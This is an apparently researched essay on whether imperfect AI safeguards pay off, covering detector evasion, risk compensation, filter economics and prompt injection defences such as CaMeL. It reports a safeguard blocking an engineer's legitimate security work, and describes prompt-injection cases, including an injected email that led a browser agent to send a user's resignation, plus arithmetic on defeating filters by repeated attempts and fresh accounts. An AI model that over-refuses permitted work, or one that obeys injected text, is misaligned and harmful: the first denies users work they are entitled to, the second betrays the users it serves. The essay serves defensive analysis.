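People can also disguise AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, had AI models imitate particular authors and found that the June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero missed 10.1% and 10.8% of the passages. "Humanizer" tools rewrite AI text to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well against these tools, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after such rewriting. Detectors may therefore mostly miss people who try to hide their use of AI. A flag can be a good reason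 to ask a student for drafts, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a student who wanted to avoid detection didn't use AI.

### Security workers and unfiltered models

False alarms can block legitimate computer security work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for weaknesses in his own product. It found one with a simple fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. By his account, applying for an exemption meant waiting several working days, showing an identity document and giving up some protection for his data, with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, and it helped him confirm and repair the flaw.

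We can't tell from one angry engineer's account how often such blocks happen, but it describes a possible harm that a count of lost minutes would miss. If he had given up, the flaw would have stayed open. If a thief had then found it, the filter would have contributed to the kind of break-in it was meant to prevent. That harm would be equivalent to an induced near-collision, and a fair estimate of the filter's benefit has to subtract it.

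He also argues that the safeguards barely affect criminals, who can use models that have none, including downloadable ones altered so that they don't refuse. If he is right, the formula's share of blocked people who have nowhere else to go is smaller than the two-thirds in the earlier example. If it were 5%, the filter would stop four or five people instead of 60, and the break-even harm for a brief block would rise from $100 to more than $1,300. If it were zero, the filter would have no benefit.

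The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. The engineer's experience suggests that GLM 5.3 was good enough to confirm and fix one known flaw in a service he understood well. It doesn't show that the same model could find an unknown flaw in a well-defended bank, or guide someone with no training. The objection is therefore a good reason to narrow filters so that they allow tasks any model can do, but a weaker reason to remove them. Narrower filters would also stop blocking many legitimate users.

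Downloadable models are close behind the leading closed ones in capability, so a filter's benefit may not last long. A few months can still matter if software companies use the time to fix flaws before criminals get equally capable tools.

Access to other tools also reduces the harm from false alarms. The engineer was delayed and frustrated, but he still got his product repaired. If criminals and engineers could switch to another tool equally easily, the filter would do little good and little harm. The result is worse if criminals can switch more easily than engineers, which is plausible because an employer may forbid its staff to use unapproved models.

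The benefit of a filter can depend on whether a company assumes that its competitors' choices are fixed. Suppose only two models can do a certain dangerous task, and neither has a filter. Each company can truthfully argue that a filter on its own model would achieve nothing, because users would switch to the other. But filters on both models would stop everyone who needs one of them to do the task.

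### Filtering or withholding

A company can also keep a dangerous ability out of its product altogether, by not training the model to have it or by not releasing the model. The table below compares the options for the service with a million requests. The third row assumes that 20,000 of the harmless requests need the same knowledge as the harmful ones, and that the company removes all of that knowledge.

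| Option | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 100 | 0 |
| Release with the filter | 10 | 9,999 |
| Train the model without the dangerous knowledge | 0 | 20,000 |
| Do not release the model | 0 | 999,900 |

Removing the knowledge stops ten more harmful requests than the filter does, but it also leaves about 10,000 more harmless requests unanswered, or 1,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. Withholding the whole model leaves about 99,000 harmless requests unanswered for each extra harmful one stopped. For ordinary fraud, it would be hard to justify losing that many useful answers to prevent one more harmful one.

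When the possible harm is much larger, the company may do better not to release the model at all, even though the filter does far more good than harm. Suppose that a harmless answer is worth $1 to the person who gets it, and that each harmful answer has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion. Each harmful answer then does $10 million of harm on average. The filter prevents $900 million of expected harm, but the ten harmful answers it misses still leave $100 million, while the harmless answers are worth less than $1 million in total.

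The objection about other tools also applies to withholding. If people can get the same dangerous help from a model that is free to download, withholding this one prevents no more harm than filtering it, and it deprives many more people of useful answers. Withholding does have an advantage when a company is unsure of its estimates. The company can release the model later if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

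### How much protection is worth buying

A company that decides to protect something still has to decide how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave the best-known answer, for a firm guarding information such as a list of customers. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds with the firm's present protection, and *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The firm's expected loss is then *vL*. If it spends a further *z* dollars, the probability of success falls from *v* to *S*, and:

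net benefit = (*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

This is the earlier formula with false alarms left out. Under it, the firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

In one of their examples, an attack is certain to succeed without more protection and *L* is $400,000. They assume that protection follows the curve *S* = *v* / (1 + *z*/100,000). The first $100,000 of spending halves the expected loss, saving $200,000, while a second $100,000 would save only about $67,000 more. The best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, which leaves an attack with a 50% chance of success. On these figures, any further spending would cost more than it saved, although a firm that accepts such a high risk may look negligent.

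Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of such curves, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. A simpler curve with the same ceiling helps explain this limit. Suppose that every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining vulnerability, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*az*), where a larger *a* means more effective protection. The best amount to spend is then ln(*avL*)/*a*. As a share of the expected loss, this equals ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *avL*, and is largest when *x* = *e*. If protection is much less effective than that, it isn't worth buying, and if it is much more effective, a small amount is enough.

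In the model, the weakest point also isn't always the best place to spend money, because the benefit depends on how much a given sum would reduce the expected loss, not on how large that loss is to begin with. In one of the two families, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a firm with $400,000 at stake should spend nothing once *v* is above roughly 0.7.

These results assume that returns diminish smoothly, that the firm has no new fixed costs, and that its spending doesn't change how likely an attack is. They also assume that the firm cares only about average losses, which is why Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic ones. Their ceiling therefore can't be used to decide how much to spend on keeping a model from helping with a weapon.

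Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every curve that met their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that met the conditions but for which the best amount to spend comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, it could approach 100%. This can happen when returns hardly diminish. If $90,000 would remove the whole of a $100,000 expected loss, and each dollar did about as much good as the one before, the firm should spend nearly all of the $90,000. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have extended the 37% rule to many other curves, but it can fail outside the conditions they set. Willemson adds that there is no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's curves describe any real form of protection.

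Protection also often comes in steps, since a company that spends half the price of a filter may get no filter. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, adapt the model to a planned Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. A company that spends slightly too little for a rating gets none of that rating's commercial benefits. In their simulations, large subsidies for the lowest rating could leave companies stuck at that level, because the next rating became less attractive by comparison.

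Another limitation is that the formula counts only the firm's own losses, while an AI company's failures can also hurt people outside the firm. Suppose that in the $400,000 example the firm would bear only $100,000 of the loss and outsiders the rest. Under the same formula, the firm should now spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. For society as a whole, the right amount to spend is still $100,000.

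Attackers may respond to what a defender does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The best amount for the defender to spend can then jump between nothing and a very large sum, and may be as high as the full potential loss. For a wide range of starting vulnerabilities, the spending level from Gordon and Loeb's model is too low.

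## When can a partial safeguard leave people worse off than none?

The break-even calculations for filters assumed that adding a safeguard changes neither how people act nor the threats they face. If it does change them, a safeguard that catches most of what it should can still increase total harm. People who feel protected may take more risks, the threat may become more severe, or failure may come later and do more damage. The evidence comes mainly from road safety and chicken vaccines, while the claim about later failure rests mostly on philosophical argument.

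### Drivers who feel safer

Risk compensation is economists' term for the tendency to take more risks when protected. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of it in 1975. US rules of 1966 had required car makers to fit seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman estimated statistically what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding he was most confident in, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

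Peltzman's explanation was that people in safer cars drove less carefully, so they had more accidents, but each one did less harm. His data over time suggested that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians died, but his data comparing many places at one time did not show this.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, an economics textbook chapter, shows how a driver could sensibly cancel out the whole safety gain. The driver chooses how intensively to drive, meaning how fast and how aggressively, and more intensity brings more risk:

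driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

satisfaction = (1 − accident risk) × driving intensity

Substituting the first line into the second gives safety × risk × (1 − risk), which is largest when the risk is 50%, however safe the car is. This risk is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. If the car becomes twice as safe and the driver changes nothing, the risk falls to 25%. But this driver gets more satisfaction by driving twice as intensively, which brings the risk back to 50%.

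The driver in the example benefits from the extra speed, but pedestrians are worse off because they face faster cars and have no seat belts. The complete loss of the safety gain depends on the formula chosen for satisfaction, and LibreTexts notes that only data can show how large the effect really is.

Later studies found a smaller effect or none. Robertson's *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and linked the federal standards to substantially fewer deaths inside cars. It also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Peltzman has since called his study "primitive". In Peltzman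 and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he adds that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

### Taxis and seat belt laws

A trial with taxi drivers in Munich tested the idea more directly. Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, had done well in tests but were not yet common. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers hypothesized that drivers would cancel out the benefit by driving less cautiously. Drivers whose taxis had the brakes took greater risks, and their collision rate did not differ significantly from that of drivers without them.

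If the two rates were really equal, the drivers lost the whole expected reduction in collisions. But a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, so the trial can't show whether the loss was complete or partial. A collision rate also doesn't show how serious the collisions were. Anti-lock brakes might also cause some accidents even when their drivers aren't reckless, since a car that stops sooner is easier to hit from behind.

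Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had much more data. American states passed seat belt laws at different times from December 1984 onwards, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in deaths between states with a law and states that did not yet have one. They counted deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in this second group should rise as more people wear them. They found no significant rise.

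They also found a likely reason why some earlier studies had blamed seat belts. In a simple comparison, states where more people wore belts had more deaths inside cars, but people are also more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. Once Cohen and Einav accounted for lasting differences between states, higher belt use was associated with fewer of these deaths. The association was stronger when they looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had produced.

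They estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 46% to 73% fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. But their results for pedestrians give little reason to blame careless driving for the gap.

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, although several alternative calculations showed an increase. Some risk compensation is therefore still possible, but it would have to be large to cancel the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 people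 a year, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to offset that.

| Study | Expected benefit | Result | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman, 1975 | Deaths about a sixth lower | No change in the death rate | About all of it, though later studies disagree |
| Munich taxis | Fewer collisions | No significant difference | Possibly all of it, but uncertain |
| Cohen and Einav, 2003 | 5,536 lives a year | 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year | 46 to 73%, with no significant sign of riskier driving |

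None of these results shows that a safety device increased total deaths. If a safeguard prevents a share *r* of harmful events and people respond by multiplying their exposure by *k*, harm becomes *k* × (1 − *r*) times its original level, so it rises only if *k* is above 1/(1 − *r*). Exposure would have to grow by more than a quarter to outweigh a safeguard that prevents 20% of harmful events, and more than tenfold to outweigh one that prevents 90%.

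### False reassurance about AI

Exposure to an AI system can grow tenfold because people choose how much power to give it. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to read its email. Without a filter against prompt injection, a successful attack costs $100 on average, because the company doesn't trust the assistant with anything important. The company then installs a filter that stops 90% of attacks, and lets the assistant make payments. A successful attack now costs $2,000. The company used to lose $10,000 for every 100 attacks. Now only ten of them succeed, but it loses $20,000.

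This may still be a sensible choice if the company knows how often the filter fails and the automatic payments are worth more than the extra $10,000. But if the company believes the filter stops everything, it has false reassurance, meaning it relies on a safeguard to do more than it can. A driver who knows how much a seat belt protects them and speeds anyway at least gets the benefit of the speed. Someone with false reassurance may accept a risk they would have refused had they known its size.

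*The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, claims that this already happens when a company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, because developers take it as permission to leave out important security controls. The engineer compares the chatbot to a bank teller who follows every rule but still helps a fraudster, because the teller sees only one transaction. Banks expect this and add limits and alarms elsewhere. He wants AI developers to do the same, for example by restricting what data each AI agent can reach.

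The advice is sensible even if the claim about developers is wrong, since limits on access help whenever a model fails. But the essay gives no data on how many developers leave out controls, or whether they would have added them if the chatbot had seemed less safe. The research on cars is a reason for caution, because Peltzman's explanation was also plausible, and most later studies found a much smaller effect than he described.

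### Vaccines and more lethal viruses

A safeguard can also make the threat itself more severe. In 2001 the biologist Sylvain Gandon and colleagues published a mathematical model of what biologists call imperfect or leaky vaccines, which protect people from illness but don't stop them infecting others. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that possible malaria vaccines inspired the model, which predicts that leaky vaccines will favour more harmful strains.

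A strain that kills quickly has little time to spread, which normally limits how lethal a strain can become. A vaccine that keeps infected animals alive removes this limit, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Virus shed per day | Days infectious | Total shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild strain, no vaccine | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Lethal strain, no vaccine | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Mild strain, vaccine | 5 | 50 | 250 |
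| Lethal strain, vaccine | 15 | 50 | 750 |

The vaccine halves the amount of virus an animal sheds each day. It also lets animals with the lethal strain live ten times as long, so they shed five times as much in total, and the lethal strain now spreads better than the mild one.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on Marek's disease, a herpesvirus disease of chickens. Since 1970, farmers have used vaccines against it that prevent illness but not infection. The researchers vaccinated half of their groups of 20 chickens, then a week later infected each group with one of five strains. Among unvaccinated birds, the mildest strain killed 60% over two months, and the two most lethal killed all of them within ten days. Very few vaccinated birds died. They shed less virus each day than unvaccinated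 birds, but those with the most lethal strains lived so much longer that they shed several orders of magnitude more in total than unvaccinated birds with the same strains.

In another experiment, the researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two most lethal strains died before infecting any of their healthy companions. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains survived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died. With a slightly less lethal strain, the companions all died in both cases, but they caught the virus about nine days earlier when the infected birds were vaccinated.

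The vaccine protected the birds that received it but led to the deaths of unvaccinated birds around them. Modern farms avoid most of this harm by vaccinating whole flocks. In a version of the experiment with commercial chickens, vaccinated companions also caught the most lethal strain, but the vaccine protected them from dying. It also kept them infectious for about two weeks longer, which helps the strain persist.

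Read and colleagues don't claim to have shown why Marek's disease became more lethal in the first place. Farming changed in other ways over the same period, and the lifespan of chickens raised for meat halved, which could also favour strains that kill faster. According to the review *Livestock disease resilience*, direct evidence that vaccines make the virus more lethal is still lacking. Read and colleagues also don't recommend giving up the vaccine, which has greatly reduced farmers' losses.

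The review also describes a more encouraging experiment. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* tested whether vaccinated birds might protect their neighbours by exposing them to less virus. Unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill when the infected birds beside them had been vaccinated. The two results are compatible because a vaccine can help the neighbours by reducing the dose if the strain would have spread anyway, but endanger them if the strain would otherwise have died out with its hosts.

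Most vaccines don't create this danger. If a vaccine stops transmission, vaccinated hosts can't spread any strain, however lethal. Read and colleagues note that most human vaccines either stop transmission, are not widely used, or are too recent to judge. Even a leaky vaccine should create the danger only if death was what kept lethal strains from spreading. *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* (Bull and Antia, 2022) questions how far the original theory applies, because it relied heavily on one particular relation between transmission, death and recovery. If a disease rarely kills, for example, preventing deaths can't much lengthen the time that hosts are infectious.

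The comparison with AI therefore holds only in some cases. An attacker who finds a new way round a filter is like a virus that evolves to escape a vaccine, a process Gandon's model deliberately leaves out. Escape makes a safeguard less useful, but does not in itself make attacks worse for people who never had the safeguard. A closer parallel would be malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to another. If the most destructive instructions quickly crash the agents they reach, they may not spread far. A safeguard that prevented the crash but let the instructions through could help them reach unprotected agents. A filter that blocks the instructions altogether works more like a vaccine that stops transmission.

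### Failures that come later and do more damage

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent her from falling in the end. Giving it to her would be wrong, they argue, because she would break a few bones if she fell now but could die if she fell later. They think that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

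1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

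It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as door locks and sterilised surgical instruments, because these don't help a danger grow.

Optimists reject the first premise, so they have to show that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making failures rarer isn't enough, because a rarer failure comes later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that fast, partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They also think that safety takes precision, which gets harder at each step, while causing damage takes none. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Even if AI helped safety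 keep pace with the danger on average, the danger could still briefly get ahead.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that a disaster with 10,000 deaths is certain. The argument also gets weaker if there is a limit to how much damage AI can do. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument would then apply only until AI reaches that limit.

Others accept that failure will happen but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary measures like this, such as developing antiviral drugs. But they point out that nobody can undo a death, and that limiting damage can also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, so a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If a measure makes failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the average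 date stays the same but the average damage rises to 34. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. With handles fixed to the rock, for example, the climber might go higher and still be safer.

A third group of replies, which the philosophers call holism, concerns more than the first failure. People might learn enough from a serious failure to prevent others, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning also applies to each later climb, and that nobody can predict the benefits with much confidence.

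The philosophers find it harder to answer an example of their own. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first disaster worse. They reply that with AI the later disasters may not be certain, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one, but they agree that this makes the overall effect complicated.

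Whether a partial safeguard leaves people worse off depends largely on what they do after the first failure. Suppose an AI system can do $1 billion of damage in its first year, and that this amount doubles every year. The system fails every year without a safeguard, but only in year 4 with one.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| People abandon the system after its first failure | $1 billion | $8 billion |
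| People keep using and improving it for four years | $15 billion | $8 billion |

In this example, the safeguard does more harm than good only if the first small failure has more than a 50% chance of making people abandon the system. The climber has to stop because a fall brings her back to the ground, but AI developers can resume from where they were after a failure. Airlines likewise kept flying after the mid-air collision at Überlingen, and aviation authorities improved TCAS.

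The third premise is more plausible for some safeguards than for others. OpenAI waited for stronger protections before it released Astra, which suggests that better safeguards can help a more powerful model reach users sooner. A filter on a model that the company would have released anyway is different, because removing it would cause harm now without making the model any less powerful. The argument is therefore a reason to examine how a safeguard affects what a company builds next, not a reason to oppose safeguards in general.

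### Signs that a safeguard is backfiring

Counting the attacks a filter misses can't reveal risk compensation, because the filter may catch the same share of attacks while its users take far greater risks. A company could instead compare total losses, and how much access people give their AI systems, before and after it installs the filter. It would help to introduce the filter in different departments at different times, as the states did with seat belt laws. Comparing companies with and without filters could mislead, because those that suffer the most attacks have the most reason to install one. Maheshri and Winston argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that even road safety researchers, who have decades of data, must choose between identifying the causes of accidents and asking only limited questions about policy.

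An experiment could distinguish false reassurance from a reasonable decision to take more risk. Researchers could give every developer in a trial the same filter, tell only some of them about it, and tell some of those how often it fails. If developers who know only that the filter exists take fewer precautions than those who don't know about it, then knowing about it is making them less careful. If developers who also know the failure rate take more precautions than those who know only that the filter exists, the less informed group was probably relying on it too much.

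Researchers have to study those without the safeguard to detect a threat that is becoming more severe, as Read and colleagues did with unvaccinated chickens. For AI agents, they could place some unprotected agents beside protected ones and others beside unprotected ones in isolated test networks, then measure how often and how seriously each group is damaged. More damage among the unprotected agents beside protected ones would suggest that the safeguard is making the threat more severe. More attacks getting past the safeguard would show only that attackers had adapted.

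Postponed failure is the hardest to detect in time, because the clearest evidence would be the disaster itself. Incidents becoming rarer but larger would be a warning, though a few large ones could also be chance. Companies' decisions may be better evidence. If a company releases more powerful models, or connects them to more important systems, because it has new safeguards, the third premise has some support. But if companies usually respond to small failures by pausing for a few weeks and then continuing as before, allowing small failures would do little to prevent a large one.

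## Can imperfect safeguards stop someone who is trying to get past them?

The break-even calculations counted each harmful request once, as if people gave up when a filter blocked them. A determined attacker tries again, and some security specialists think repeated attempts make even a filter with a very low miss rate nearly worthless. Whether they are right depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails and what a successful one achieves.

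### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for ten attempts on a filter that misses 10% also works for a filter that misses only 1%. If *p* is the miss rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through at least once in *k* attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the filter misses 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
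| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A program can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. If a filter missed only 0.1% of attempts, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. An attacker who finds a working method can also share it with people who then succeed on their first try.

Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts. If the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point with each further attempt, the chance of at least one success is 43% after ten attempts and 90% after 20. But the formula can also overstate the danger. A miss rate of 1% might mean that one attacker in 100 has a method that always works, while the other 99 will fail however often they try. The miss rate alone doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

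### What failure costs the attacker

The formula also assumes that failed attempts are free. Suppose instead that each one has a 20% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. On any attempt, the attacker then has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19.8% chance (99% × 20%) of failing and losing the account. Otherwise they can try again. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is therefore:

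0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) = 4.8%

An attacker with one account now has a 4.8% chance of getting through instead of 63%, although the filter itself is no better. When misses are rare, this chance is roughly the miss rate divided by the chance of closure, so doubling the chance of closure helps about as much as halving the miss rate.

An attacker who can open new accounts can undo much of the effect of account closures. The chance of success rises to 39% with ten accounts, 63% with 20 and 91% with 50. On average the attacker needs 100 attempts, the same as without closures, but has to spread them over about 21 accounts.

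Closing accounts therefore deters attackers by making them pay for new ones. It gives little protection if new accounts are free. If each one costs $50 in fees, phone numbers and false documents, an attacker spends about $1,040 on average for each success. That would deter someone who hoped to make $500 from a fraud, but not someone who hoped to steal $1 million. An identity check that made accounts more expensive would deter more people.

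Innocent users can also lose their accounts. If the filter blocked five of a security engineer's legitimate requests, she would have a 67% chance of losing her account under the same rule. A single block is therefore too little evidence to close an account or accuse anyone.

### Why prompt injection is likely to last

Closing accounts does little to stop prompt injection, because the user is usually the victim. Someone can hide an instruction in an email to 10,000 people and attack up to 10,000 AI assistants without opening an account with the company that runs them. The company can block the sender, but the sender can easily get a new email address. A filter will tend to treat identical emails alike, so the attack will probably fail almost everywhere or succeed in a great many places at once.

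In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a pessimistic assessment by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats that text as a command.

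Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A developer's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which parts of the text are data, or try to detect attacks, but David C argues that these methods impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

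OpenAI took a similar view the same month. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI trained an AI attacker by trial and error to find weaknesses in its Atlas agent before outsiders did. The attacker could test an idea on a simulated agent and see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't do. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. This shows that OpenAI can find and repair weaknesses, but the company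 gave no figures for how often attacks succeeded before and after the repair. It still advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, thinks partial protection of this kind isn't good enough. People often tell him that a measure that works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) answers that parameterised queries do give complete protection against SQL injection, and a developer who applies them wrongly can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. If they worked only 99% of the time, he argues, nothing that relied on a database would be safe, because attackers would look for the other 1%. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison discussed in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), found that most of the published defences it tested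 failed against adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to a defence.

Willison is right that a random sample of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. His comparison with SQL injection is weaker, because the fact that databases could be completely protected doesn't show that language models can be. If David C is right, nobody can build an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models, and rejecting a filter for lacking one would be the nirvana fallacy.

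A filter that catches 99% of attacks can still stop careless attackers and make skilled ones work harder. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, so an organisation that investigates failed attempts may discover an attack early. The danger is false reassurance, as with the company that installed a filter and then let its assistant make payments. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when there is a better alternative to relying on the filter, as there often is for agents.

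### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A company can assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive its agent, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model reads something from another party, its permissions should drop to that party's level. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more power than its user would give the stranger.

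An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can trick such an agent into sending the private data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. A research assistant that reads the web but has no access to private files has nothing confidential to leak, although an attacker might still distort its answers.

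CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three but controls how they connect. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, find the address, send the reminder.
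2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
3. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from an untrusted email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these labels record both where a piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks the label against a rule. If the address isn't one that the user already trusts, it can ask the user to approve it.

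A hidden instruction in the email might fool the quarantined model into returning a thief's address, but it can't add a new step to the program, such as forwarding the user's other emails. The check in step 4 is meant to catch the wrong address. Neither protection depends on recognising the attack. If the software works correctly, repeated attempts to add a forbidden step no longer improve the attacker's chances.

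The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The privileged model has to plan everything before it sees any data, which makes a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" difficult or impossible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop on 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four others. The study protected every agent with CaMeL's fixed plans but set no rules about data, so it left out the check in step 4. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

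The data rules can make the system fail even more tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching them on halved CaMeL's success on a set of banking tasks. Their own design, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL did without the data rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They tested their own system on only one set of tasks, but the result suggests that better engineering can recover some of the lost tasks. They also found ways for private information to get past CaMeL's labels, so a design that offers a guarantee in principle can still contain mistakes.

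On a separate set of tasks containing prompt injections, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's fixed plans reduced successful attacks from an average of 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Even without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded, and those on Fable 5 succeeded only 1.5% of the time. On these figures alone, someone using a strong model might reasonably decide that CaMeL prevents too many tasks from being completed for the little protection it adds. But the researchers warn that the attacks in the test may have been too weak to show how GPT-5.5 would do against adaptive attackers, against whom a guarantee matters most.

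A company can weigh the lost tasks against the attacks prevented. Suppose an assistant would otherwise complete 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $2, and a successful attack costs $5,000. Losing 134 tasks costs $268 a month, so the limits pay for themselves if they prevent one attack every 18 months. If they halve the number of completed tasks, they have to prevent one every five months. Limits on an agent that can empty a bank account may easily prevent attacks that often, but limits on one that sorts recipes are unlikely to prevent even one every 18 months.

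The company can also apply stricter limits to riskier actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three levels of checks. The agent could do harmless things, such as listing calendar events, after a basic check. It would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files. Sending an email or making a payment would require full checks and more than one form of approval. They expect this to let the agent complete many of the tasks that CaMeL blocks, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

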